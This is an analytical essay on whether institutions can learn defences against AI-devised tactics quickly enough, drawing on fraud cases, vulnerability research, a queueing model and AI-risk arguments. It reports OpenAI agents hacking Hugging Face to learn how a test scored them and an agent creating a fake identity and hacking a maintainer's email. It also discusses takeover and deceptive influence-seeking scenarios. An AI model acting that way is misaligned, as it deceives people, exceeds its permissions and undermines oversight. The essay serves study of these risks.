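# Can human institutions learn to defend against AI-devised tactics quickly enough?

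## What it means to learn a defence in time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are beginning to find attacks, and ways of persuading people, that no human devised. It is an open question whether governments, companies and other institutions can learn to defend against them before serious harm occurs. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, and then a call in which AI imitated the voice of a lawyer he knew. He had the bank send €95 million abroad, and some €36 million was still missing in September, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the bank had encountered this trick before.

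A defence against an AI-devised tactic is any change in behaviour, technique or rules that reduces the harm the tactic does. The time to defence runs from the tactic's first use until most of its targets are protected. "In time" is harder to define because it depends on how fast new tactics arrive and how much damage each can do in the meantime.

### New tactics, and old ones made cheaper

Most of the tactics in the Fideuram fraud were old. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out that it follows the pattern of "CEO fraud", in which criminals pose as an executive and talk an employee into authorising a payment. Even the use of AI had precedents. In 2024 the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, lost $25 million. An employee had been suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until a faked finance chief confirmed it in a video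 conference. In 2025 fraudsters used a clone of an Italian minister's voice to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, though the money was later recovered.

The tactic used against Fideuram was AI-assisted, meaning a known human method that AI makes cheaper or faster. An AI-originated tactic is a method of attack or manipulation that an AI system found or chose itself, and only this kind tests whether defenders can learn something new. Somebody at Fideuram could have hung up and rung the lawyer back on a number already on file, a precaution much older than voice cloning. The loss is evidence about how effectively existing precautions reach the people who need them, but hardly any evidence about whether banks can invent new ones.

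The distinction is not always clear. A defence that worked only because an attack was difficult can fail once the attack becomes easy. Recognising a friend's voice was a decent check when few criminals could imitate one, but Il Post notes that recordings from interviews, conferences and company videos are now enough to build a copy. The bank then needs a different check, but it can use one that already exists.

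In most of the malicious activity investigators have caught so far, AI has helped people carry out known tactics rather than devised new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), written after the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Earlier that year, according to SC Media, Google's analysts had found "productivity gains" rather than "novel capabilities". By November, Google (2025) was reporting that attackers were experimenting with new kinds of operation, including malware that rewrites its own code while running to evade detection. A year later, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with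 much greater speed and scale".

The scarcity of new methods in real attacks may reflect a lack of need, since an attacker who can still get in through an old hole has little reason to look for a new one. It therefore doesn't prove that AI cannot originate tactics.

Two cases from 2026 come closer to the AI-originated side. In May, Google described a criminal group that had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw whose maker has not yet issued a fix. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, in a widely used administration tool. The group planned to use it on a mass scale, but its mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered, and the vendor has since issued a patch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The vendor had to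 learn about this particular flaw, but it already knew how to fix flaws of that kind, because login bypasses are a familiar exploit class (a group of attacks that rely on the same kind of weakness).

In the other, more fundamental case, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. These flaws are mathematical and have always been there, but human cryptographers had evidently not made them public. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, so as far as anyone outside knows, no one has yet used the discovery as a tactic.

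### Four stages of learning

An institution that faces a new tactic has to notice the harm, work out the method, devise a defence and spread it to everyone exposed.

Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, and a bank in China returned €40 million at once. Noticing is not always so easy, because a good deception resembles ordinary business. A payment of nearly €100 million was within the normal range for an operation of this type, and Fideuram manages €450 billion. Working out the method meant piecing together three channels that each made the others more believable: the message created urgency, the call added a trusted voice, and emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details.

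Banks had already devised one defence that needs none of this investigation. If the receiving bank hears of a fraud while the money is still in the account, it may be able to block the money. This works the same way whether the voice on the phone was real or cloned, or there was no call, so institutions can sometimes skip the second stage. But it only works before the money leaves the account, and the missing €36 million had probably already been converted into cryptocurrency.

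The Italian case looks worst at the spreading stage. The Hong Kong loss was two years old and the Moratti fraud one year old when the call came. The press did not report the Fideuram case until September, seven months after it happened, so banks that Fideuram had not alerted could learn little from it before then. Governments try to speed this stage up. In June 2026, India's cybercrime coordination centre issued a nationwide advisory on deepfake fraud that urged banks and payment firms to strengthen their identity checks immediately (The New Indian Express, *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*, 2026). An advisory only begins the stage, because each bank then has to change its own procedures.

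Releasing a software fix can even increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. Matthews describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. It examined developers' updates, identified which weaknesses they had fixed, and wrote attacks for machines whose owners had not yet installed the updates.

The cryptographic weaknesses are an extreme example because the defence existed before they were discovered. Standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, so institutions only have to switch to them. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew of the problem before almost anyone else and have every reason to hurry, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, though they expect to finish critical systems earlier.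 Their previous target was several years away. Hospitals and town councils will presumably take longer.

This is why the slowest stage largely determines the total time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing an attack, working out its method and devising a defence take a month each, and spreading the defence takes 15 months, for a total of 18. Doubling the speed of the first three stages would save 1.5 months, while doubling the speed of the last would save 7.5. An AI tool that worked out the attack's method in an hour instead of a month would help, but by itself it would only reduce the time to defence to about 17 months.

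Defences spread slowly partly because institutions have to turn what people know into routines. Levitt and March (1988) write that organisations learn "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior", and they count forms, rules, procedures, conventions, strategies and technologies as routines. Fideuram's chairman presumably learned a great deal about cloned voices, but he resigned in March, and his knowledge protects the bank only if somebody has turned it into a rule about who must confirm a large transfer and how. Such a rule also protects employees who have never heard of voice cloning. With a software patch, employees don't even have to remember a rule.

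Levitt and March's account also suggests that institutions will struggle with tactics that have no precedent, because routines rest more on interpretations of the past than on anticipation of the future, and change in small steps as results come in. Organisations also distinguish more sharply between success and failure than among degrees of either, so they may count a near miss, or a fraud where the money is recovered, as a success and learn very little from it.

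### A queue of undefended tactics

A simple model shows how these quantities fit together. It is an illustration, and its inputs are made up.

Treat each new tactic as a customer joining a queue. It joins at first use and leaves when most of its targets have protection. Little's law, a standard result about queues, then gives the number of tactics open at any time:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of undefended tactics, λ (lambda) is the number of new tactics per year, and W is the average number of years it takes to defend against one. If four new tactics appear each year and each takes 18 months to defend against, L is 4 × 1.5, so six tactics are undefended at any time, on average.

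Little's law follows from simple arithmetic. If A is the area under a day-by-day plot of the number of open tactics over a period of length T, then A/T is the average number open. If N tactics arrived in that period, A/N is the average time each spent open and N/T is the arrival rate. Multiplying these two gives A/T again, because N cancels. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that an item in the queue is also waiting, so each day it spends there adds to both the queue count and the total waiting time. The result is exact over any finite period, even if arrivals bunch, and regardless of the order in which defenders deal with tactics.

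A defence learned against one tactic also works, to some extent, against tactics not yet seen, and that extent is called generalisation. If existing defences stop a share g of new tactics, only the rest join the queue, and L becomes λ(1 − g)W. With g at one half, the number of open tactics falls from six to three.

| New tactics per year | Share already covered | Time to defence | Open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
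| 4 | none | 18 months | 6 |
| 4 | half | 18 months | 3 |
| 8 | half | 18 months | 6 |
| 8 | half | 9 months | 3 |
| 8 | three quarters | 18 months | 3 |

If new tactics arrive twice as fast, the time to defence has to halve to keep the number of open tactics from growing, unless defences come to generalise better. If arrivals keep doubling, the time to defence has to keep halving, and eventually it reaches a limit set by whatever part of the process cannot be shortened. For example, if spreading a defence always takes at least a year, and eight new tactics arrive each year with half of them already covered by existing defences, at least four will remain open however much the earlier stages improve. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about institutions is in effect about which of these quantities will change fastest.

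The average can hide large differences between tactics. Suppose three of the four yearly tactics are software flaws that defenders close in two months, and the fourth is a way of manipulating people that takes five and a half years to counter. The average time to defence is still 18 months and six tactics are still open, but five or six of them will be manipulation tactics, so patching software faster would hardly change the total.

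Little also warns that the law puts its user "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". If arrivals doubled tomorrow and every defence still took 18 months, the backlog would climb for 18 months before levelling off at twice its old size. For the first few of those months, an institution watching only its backlog could think it was coping. Records of completed defences also give too favourable a picture, because they leave out the tactics nobody has yet countered, which may take the longest to counter.

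The model leaves out the size of each harm. Three open tactics are tolerable if each costs a large bank tens of millions of euros, but not if one of them can do damage from which the institution, or the society around it, never recovers. After such damage, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson. A defence against a harm of that size must therefore be ready before the tactic is first used. The time to prepare it includes any adaptation buffer, the period between an AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

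### Where the numbers can come from

Nobody has a long record of AI-originated tactics to use in the formula, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields, each of which covers a different part of the formula. Biologists can measure the time to defence in prey populations that decline and sometimes recover after a new predator arrives. Computer security researchers can measure both the time to defence and the arrival rate, because people in their field date and count flaws, fixes and attacks. Fraud research is mostly useful for measuring generalisation, which is whether people or software trained on one kind of deception catch another.

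Prey that meet an introduced predator are a useful comparison for institutions facing AI-devised tactics, because nothing in the prey's history has prepared them for the predator's way of hunting. Biologists call the failure to recognise such a predator, or to respond to it effectively, prey naiveté. They can observe whether this naiveté wears off in species that nobody has coached, which is a cleaner test than human institutions usually offer.

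The analogy breaks down because prey and institutions pass on lessons differently. Some animals learn from one another, but much of the adjustment in a prey population comes through deaths. A bank can read about another bank's loss and copy that bank's rule the same week. It can also rehearse for an attack that has not happened yet, as the designers of post-quantum standards did. This should let institutions adapt faster than prey, but attackers have the same advantages. Unlike a fox hunting rabbits, exploit_agent worked from the defenders' own fixes. Biology can therefore help explain what makes learning slow, but it gives no basis for converting generations into months.

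## The case that institutions will adapt in time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to take decades to transform the economy, because a new method does little until somebody builds products on it and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electric dynamos for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign the whole layout.

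They advise governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect some people to get around restrictions, which would leave a society that had relied on restrictions with few other defences. They also doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing campaign from a phishing attack, in which a message tricks someone into handing over a password. They would rather strengthen the email filters, browser warnings and security training that defenders have developed against human attackers over decades.

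Slow diffusion supports this case less than it may seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", but a hospital that wants to defend itself does. Slow diffusion may protect jobs, but when it comes to attacks it mostly handicaps defenders, so the optimists need other arguments. Four matter here, and each amounts to a claim that defenders will respond faster, that fewer new tactics will arrive, or that existing defences already cover most of them.

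### People react once they can see the harm

*Always Account for Adaptation*, a blog essay on AI, argues that many AI forecasts wrongly assume society won't respond to a new danger. Its author made the same mistake about COVID. In early March 2020, while stocking up on beans in a Helsinki supermarket where nobody else seemed worried, the author expected the virus to spread quickly through Western countries and overwhelm their hospitals. A week later the bean shelf was empty. Most societies responded, late and clumsily but often aggressively, and most hospitals coped.

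If hidden instructions on web pages can hijack AI agents, people will let their agents read only approved sites. If anyone can fake a video, people will stop trusting videos from strangers. Similarly, people should become harder to persuade as AI gets better at arguing. A convincing argument is evidence for a claim only to the extent that listeners are more likely to hear one when the claim is true than when it is false. If they used to be four times as likely to hear one for a true claim, hearing it should have moved them from 50% to 80% confidence. Once AI can argue equally well for any claim, hearing a convincing argument should leave them at 50%.

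All this assumes that people can see the harm, know roughly what causes it, and have time to react before the worst of it. The author concedes that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are "secret, concentrated, and develop very suddenly". Adapting also has downsides. If nobody trusts a stranger's phone footage, genuine eyewitness videos lose their value too, and the author expects losses of this kind to make up a large part of AI's impact.

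Elections offer some evidence for the argument. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall predicting that AI "would not lead to a misinformation apocalypse". They examined the known uses of AI in 2024 elections that WIRED had collected. Half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they list election manipulation among the widely predicted risks that "have not materialized". However, a collection of known cases cannot include deceptions that nobody detected. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also reports that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. Those risks would hardly deter an anonymous group or a foreign intelligence service.

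Forecasts of cyber catastrophe have a poor record too. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that AI executives preparing for a devastating attack are following a thirty-year-old script that treats disaster as inevitable and assumes the public will panic. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* recalls a US defence secretary's warning of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and notes that no such global catastrophe followed. But for most of those thirty years, attacks required scarce, skilled labour, and AI may remove that limit. *Always Account for Adaptation* accepts this point but replies that most people's security is so poor that they could improve it a lot, fairly cheaply, if the threat grew.

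Legislatures can't rewrite laws as quickly as individuals can stop trusting videos. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), most US state laws on political deepfakes only require disclosure. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that lawmakers will be "addressing yesterday's problems".

Optimists reply that a visible but limited incident can prompt institutions to prepare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* gives the example of the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread out of control in 1988 and infected a tenth of the machines on the internet. Industry and government responded by preparing for deliberate attacks. In a recent parallel, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts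 AI models, to find out how a test was scoring them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, count this incident as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

This seems right for worms and clumsy agents. It is less reassuring about manipulation, because people who never learn they were manipulated can't report it. The blogger Dynomight worries that AI could work its way into the circles of friends and experts that people rely on instead of arguments. *Always Account for Adaptation* answers that rival AI systems would have reason to expose one another, which assumes that several capable rivals exist.

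### Defenders can search their own systems first

A software maker has the source code, can test a program before releasing it, and can protect every user with one fix. Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program malformed inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download a fuzzer, but fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for their development and had better access to the systems being tested. *AI as Normal Technology* applies the lesson to AI: "advances in automated vulnerability detection tend to favor defenders over attackers".

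Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, made a bolder claim in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser and his team had fixed them. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," he wrote. In his account, the industry had until then fought attackers to a draw by making attacks very expensive. An attacker could still spend months of costly human effort to find one flaw, while defenders had to worry about all of them. If machines can find every flaw that humans can, discovery becomes cheap for everyone and attackers gain less from those months of searching. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, thinks AI is advancing at just the right pace for engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them, although security fixes now take 27% of the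 team's engineering effort.

The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Holley, on one condition. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the technology favours defenders if they can patch "and push those patches out to users quickly". The argument also assumes that defenders get equally good tools no later than attackers do.

Firefox has had trouble meeting Schneier's condition. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The researchers had it study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the underlying flaws and built an attack that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim loaded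 a web page. The attack worked on six recent Firefox releases.

Mozilla is trying to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September and that Mozilla keeps reports of security bugs private until most users have the update. Keeping the reports private would not have stopped GLM 5.3, which worked from the published fixes. Faster releases do help, but an attacker who works quickly can still exploit a bug before users get the update.

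Firefox is also close to a best case, because it has a dedicated security team and free access to leading AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. Hurrying can also cause problems. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026), links the technology outages of November 2026 to efforts to patch flaws that AI had found.

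Outside observers are less confident than Holley. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars have debated for decades whether cyberspace favours attack or defence, and that they appear to lean towards attack. Josh Aas doubts that human researchers would now be better than AI at reducing the flaws in a program. But in the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he says he does not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

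### Flaws may run out

"The defects are finite," Holley wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, and he expects defenders to be able to find them all. If he is right, each fix leaves attackers with fewer defects to exploit, and new attacks on that software should eventually become rare.

How good do the tools have to be? Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its maker searches first and fixes whatever turns up, and then an attacker searches with an equally good tool. If each search finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, the attacker finds on average

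100 × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. A tool that finds 10% of flaws leaves the attacker with 9. A tool that finds half of them leaves 25, one that finds 90% leaves 9 again, and one that finds 99% leaves about one. Better tools therefore make things worse before they make them better, even when the defender always goes first. Real searches probably overlap more than this, because both sides find the easy flaws, and that helps the defender.

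It is hard to tell how far along this curve Firefox is. A scan with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes, and the Mythos scan then led to 271. Months later, a specialised OpenAI model found 81 more vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The fall from 271 to 81 is consistent with a dwindling supply, but the earlier jump from 22 to 271 shows that a low count from one model is weak evidence of how many a better one would find.

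One objection is that programmers and AI systems keep adding code. If AI produces complicated new flaws faster than it finds old ones, the number of flaws will grow again. Holley concedes in a footnote that his conclusion depends on software remaining comprehensible to humans. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer the objection by pointing out that engineers already use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, to check AI-written code.

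The argument hardly applies to people, because nobody can list and patch their weaknesses. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, deception mattered less in the early days of cybersecurity because software flaws were plentiful. If those flaws become scarce, attackers will probably put more effort into deceiving people.

### Most attacks reuse known methods

Holley said the Mythos scan found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to PC Gamer's *Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively*. In other words, AI had found more flaws but not a new kind of flaw. A defence against a whole kind of flaw should work regardless of who finds the next example. The security firm TrustedSec adds in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that criminals still get in through "the same doors defenders left open last quarter".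 Closing those doors makes an organisation safer from both human and AI attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, AI manipulators will stay roughly within the range of skill that con artists have already shown. They give little weight to experiments in which an AI persuades people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objects that evolution had no particular reason to bring humans to the limit of such abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that human ability has always included tools as well as biology, and that AI is one of those tools.

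The argument assumes that attackers will keep using familiar methods, or at least that whatever AI devises will resemble them. But attackers may not have needed new methods yet, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found count against generalising from Holley's remark. The best available reply is that some defences work without anticipating the method. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, each person or program gets only the access it needs, so an intruder who gets in by an unknown route is still locked out of most of the system.

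### If AI improves very fast

Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, and they don't try to describe a world beyond the one they expect. Yet they say in the guide that their thesis would hold even if AI did improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it, in organisations, laws and control over access. That is plausible for employment but less convincing for attacks, since they have already granted that attackers can avoid most of those limits.

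Of the four arguments, the one from visible harm depends most on the premise, because it requires time between a tactic's first clumsy uses and its most damaging ones. Fast progress might even strengthen the claim that flaws will run out, if defenders get the better tools first and can install fixes just as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so any lead defenders have is likely to be short.

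By September 2026 the two had concluded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking, and had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they call for urgent action. Their analysis had always excluded military AI. They describe the US government's record on resilience as "underwhelming", and now argue that institutions can adapt in time if somebody funds the work.

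### What would count against this view

A rising count of vulnerabilities would not refute the claim that institutions will adapt in time, since defenders find and fix many of them. The count can also rise because reporting practices change. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug found internally in Firefox, where it used to group several under one CVE number.

The argument from visible harm would be weaker if institutions repeatedly suffered large losses to tactics that had been public for a year or more, even though a cheap precaution was available. Fideuram's loss is one such case. A devastating first use of a tactic, with no smaller incident before it, would be stronger evidence against the view that institutions will adapt in time, because it would directly contradict the continuity hypothesis.

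The claim that defenders benefit most would be weaker if losses at hospitals and town councils kept growing while browsers became safer, because that would mean good tools were not reaching the people who need them. The claim that flaws are finite would be weaker if each new model kept finding as many serious flaws as the last in code that nobody had changed. There would be less reason to trust old defences if investigators could fit fewer attacks into known classes over time, or if AI clearly beat trained human persuaders in an experiment where subjects who gave in lost something that really mattered to them.

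## The case that institutions will learn too slowly

Banks, hospitals and ministries take months or years to change their procedures. If AI gives attackers new abilities faster than that, each defence will be out of date by the time most targets have it. Institutions could then fall further behind each year even while learning as quickly as they ever have. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may outstrip the "adaptive capacity of regulatory institutions".

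The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours for the best public models, measured on a newer and harder set of tasks. At the estimated rate, it would grow about 32-fold in 18 months, so a defence that took that long to spread would face far more capable attackers at the end than at the start.

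### What doubles every 3.6 months

METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, has a model attempt many tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length t at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, and a model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

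Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for defenders, who have to get nearly everything right. Attackers can try again after a failure, but this helps them less than a 50% success rate suggests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

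The growth rate of AI time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI got from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

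It is much less clear how far the trend extends beyond METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

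These limits weaken the pessimistic case less than they might seem to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Attacking software is work of this kind, because a program can test whether an attack succeeds, and so is writing a fix. But a computer can't check the work of persuading a hospital to take its machines offline for an evening and install the fix. AI may therefore speed up both attack and repair without much changing how quickly defences spread, which is often the slowest stage.

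Institutions may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had joined METR and thought her software forecasts "much too conservative", as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Outsiders know even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave governments preparing for a change they can't examine.

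### Methods nobody recognises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online companion to their chapter "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI as "a dicey affair".

Yudkowsky (2015) had developed one of the underlying ideas ten years earlier in *Cognitive uncontainability*, which considers opponents whose possible strategies we can't all hold in our minds. A novice facing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do, but at least understands the rules. *Strong uncontainability*, an essay on a more extreme version, gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living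 room, but never air conditioning. Even a full blueprint wouldn't convince them, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature.

The argument is that institutions recognise an attack because they know what causes harm, and a more capable opponent knows causes of harm that they don't. The opponent can therefore choose a method that looks innocent even to somebody watching every step, and the method keeps working because nobody sees a reason to stop it.

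In this form the argument assumes capabilities beyond any that researchers have observed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of the most striking recent cases, a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second identity that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. The agent chose these tactics itself, so they count as AI-originated, but they were rather familiar. People have used fake supporters online for decades. The cryptographic weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the air conditioner example, because human experts had apparently missed them. Yet researchers could recognise the weaknesses once AI had found them, much as Go players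 have come to understand machine moves that first looked like mistakes.

A method's effects can also be obvious even when the method itself is incomprehensible. The tenth-century visitor would notice that the room had gone cold, and a bank can freeze a suspicious transfer without knowing how the thief arranged it. *Strong uncontainability* also notes that the danger varies by subject. Chemists understand their field well enough to know that no amount of intelligence would turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is far less well understood and has often produced surprises, so the argument is more worrying for manipulation than for a tightly specified computer system.

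Holders of the view can reply that nobody should expect to see such methods until an AI capable of them exists. That is true, but it means today's evidence can hardly count against them. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique of the book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Institutions might get a lot of useful practice against weaker systems.

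Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* offers a better reply, arguing that even "merely human-level" AI could win if its numbers and resources came to rival humanity's. This argument needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't rely on mysterious methods. It also makes the problem one of speed and volume again, since defenders could understand every tactic and still be unable to answer them all.

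### Failures that leave no second try

Suppose a bank faces 100 new frauds, each of which costs it a thousandth of its capital, and it never falls for the same one twice. It loses a tenth of its capital and survives. But if one of those frauds would destroy the bank on first use, learning perfectly from experience doesn't help.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, thinks small failures may teach us least about the worst ones. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he supposes that training sometimes produces AI systems that seek influence. While people can still correct them, such systems gain most by being useful and looking harmless. They change their behaviour once people could no longer recover, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together. Handling minor failures well could add to the danger,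 because society then "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

Humans could lose control without a dramatic attack. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined humans delegating work to something like 100 billion AI workers. Humans would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose it.

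Ordinary fraud and hacking rarely fit this pattern. Fideuram lost tens of millions of euros and stayed in business. Even when a hack bankrupts a company, its competitors can learn from the attack. The argument applies mainly to failures that hit nearly everyone at once or destroy the means of responding.

The theft of a powerful AI model, or of the methods for building one, is a fairly ordinary crime that may be an exception, because the developer can tighten its security afterwards but can't get every copy back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Christiano estimated that repairing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. At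 METR's rate, the time horizon would grow between threefold and tenfold in six to 12 months.

Optimists can answer that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were clumsy and easily caught, as useful warnings should be. Christiano allows for such early failures but argues that more sophisticated systems would hide better. Defenders could use AI to watch for them, though he worries that the monitoring systems would face the same pressures to seek influence. Much depends on how often training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano wrote in 2019 that he didn't know.

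### Harm without an event

Some harms never produce an incident for anyone to investigate. People can learn by trial and error what gets Bob to vote for Alice, Christiano writes in the same essay, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning lets organisations try vast numbers of strategies for reaching measurable goals, and the successful ones may include manipulative tactics that nobody designed. In his scenario, people spot the problem and choose better measures for a while, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to correct. Meanwhile, many people are growing richer, experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

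Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. In their account, economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour. Once AI does most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and all this can happen during an economic boom.

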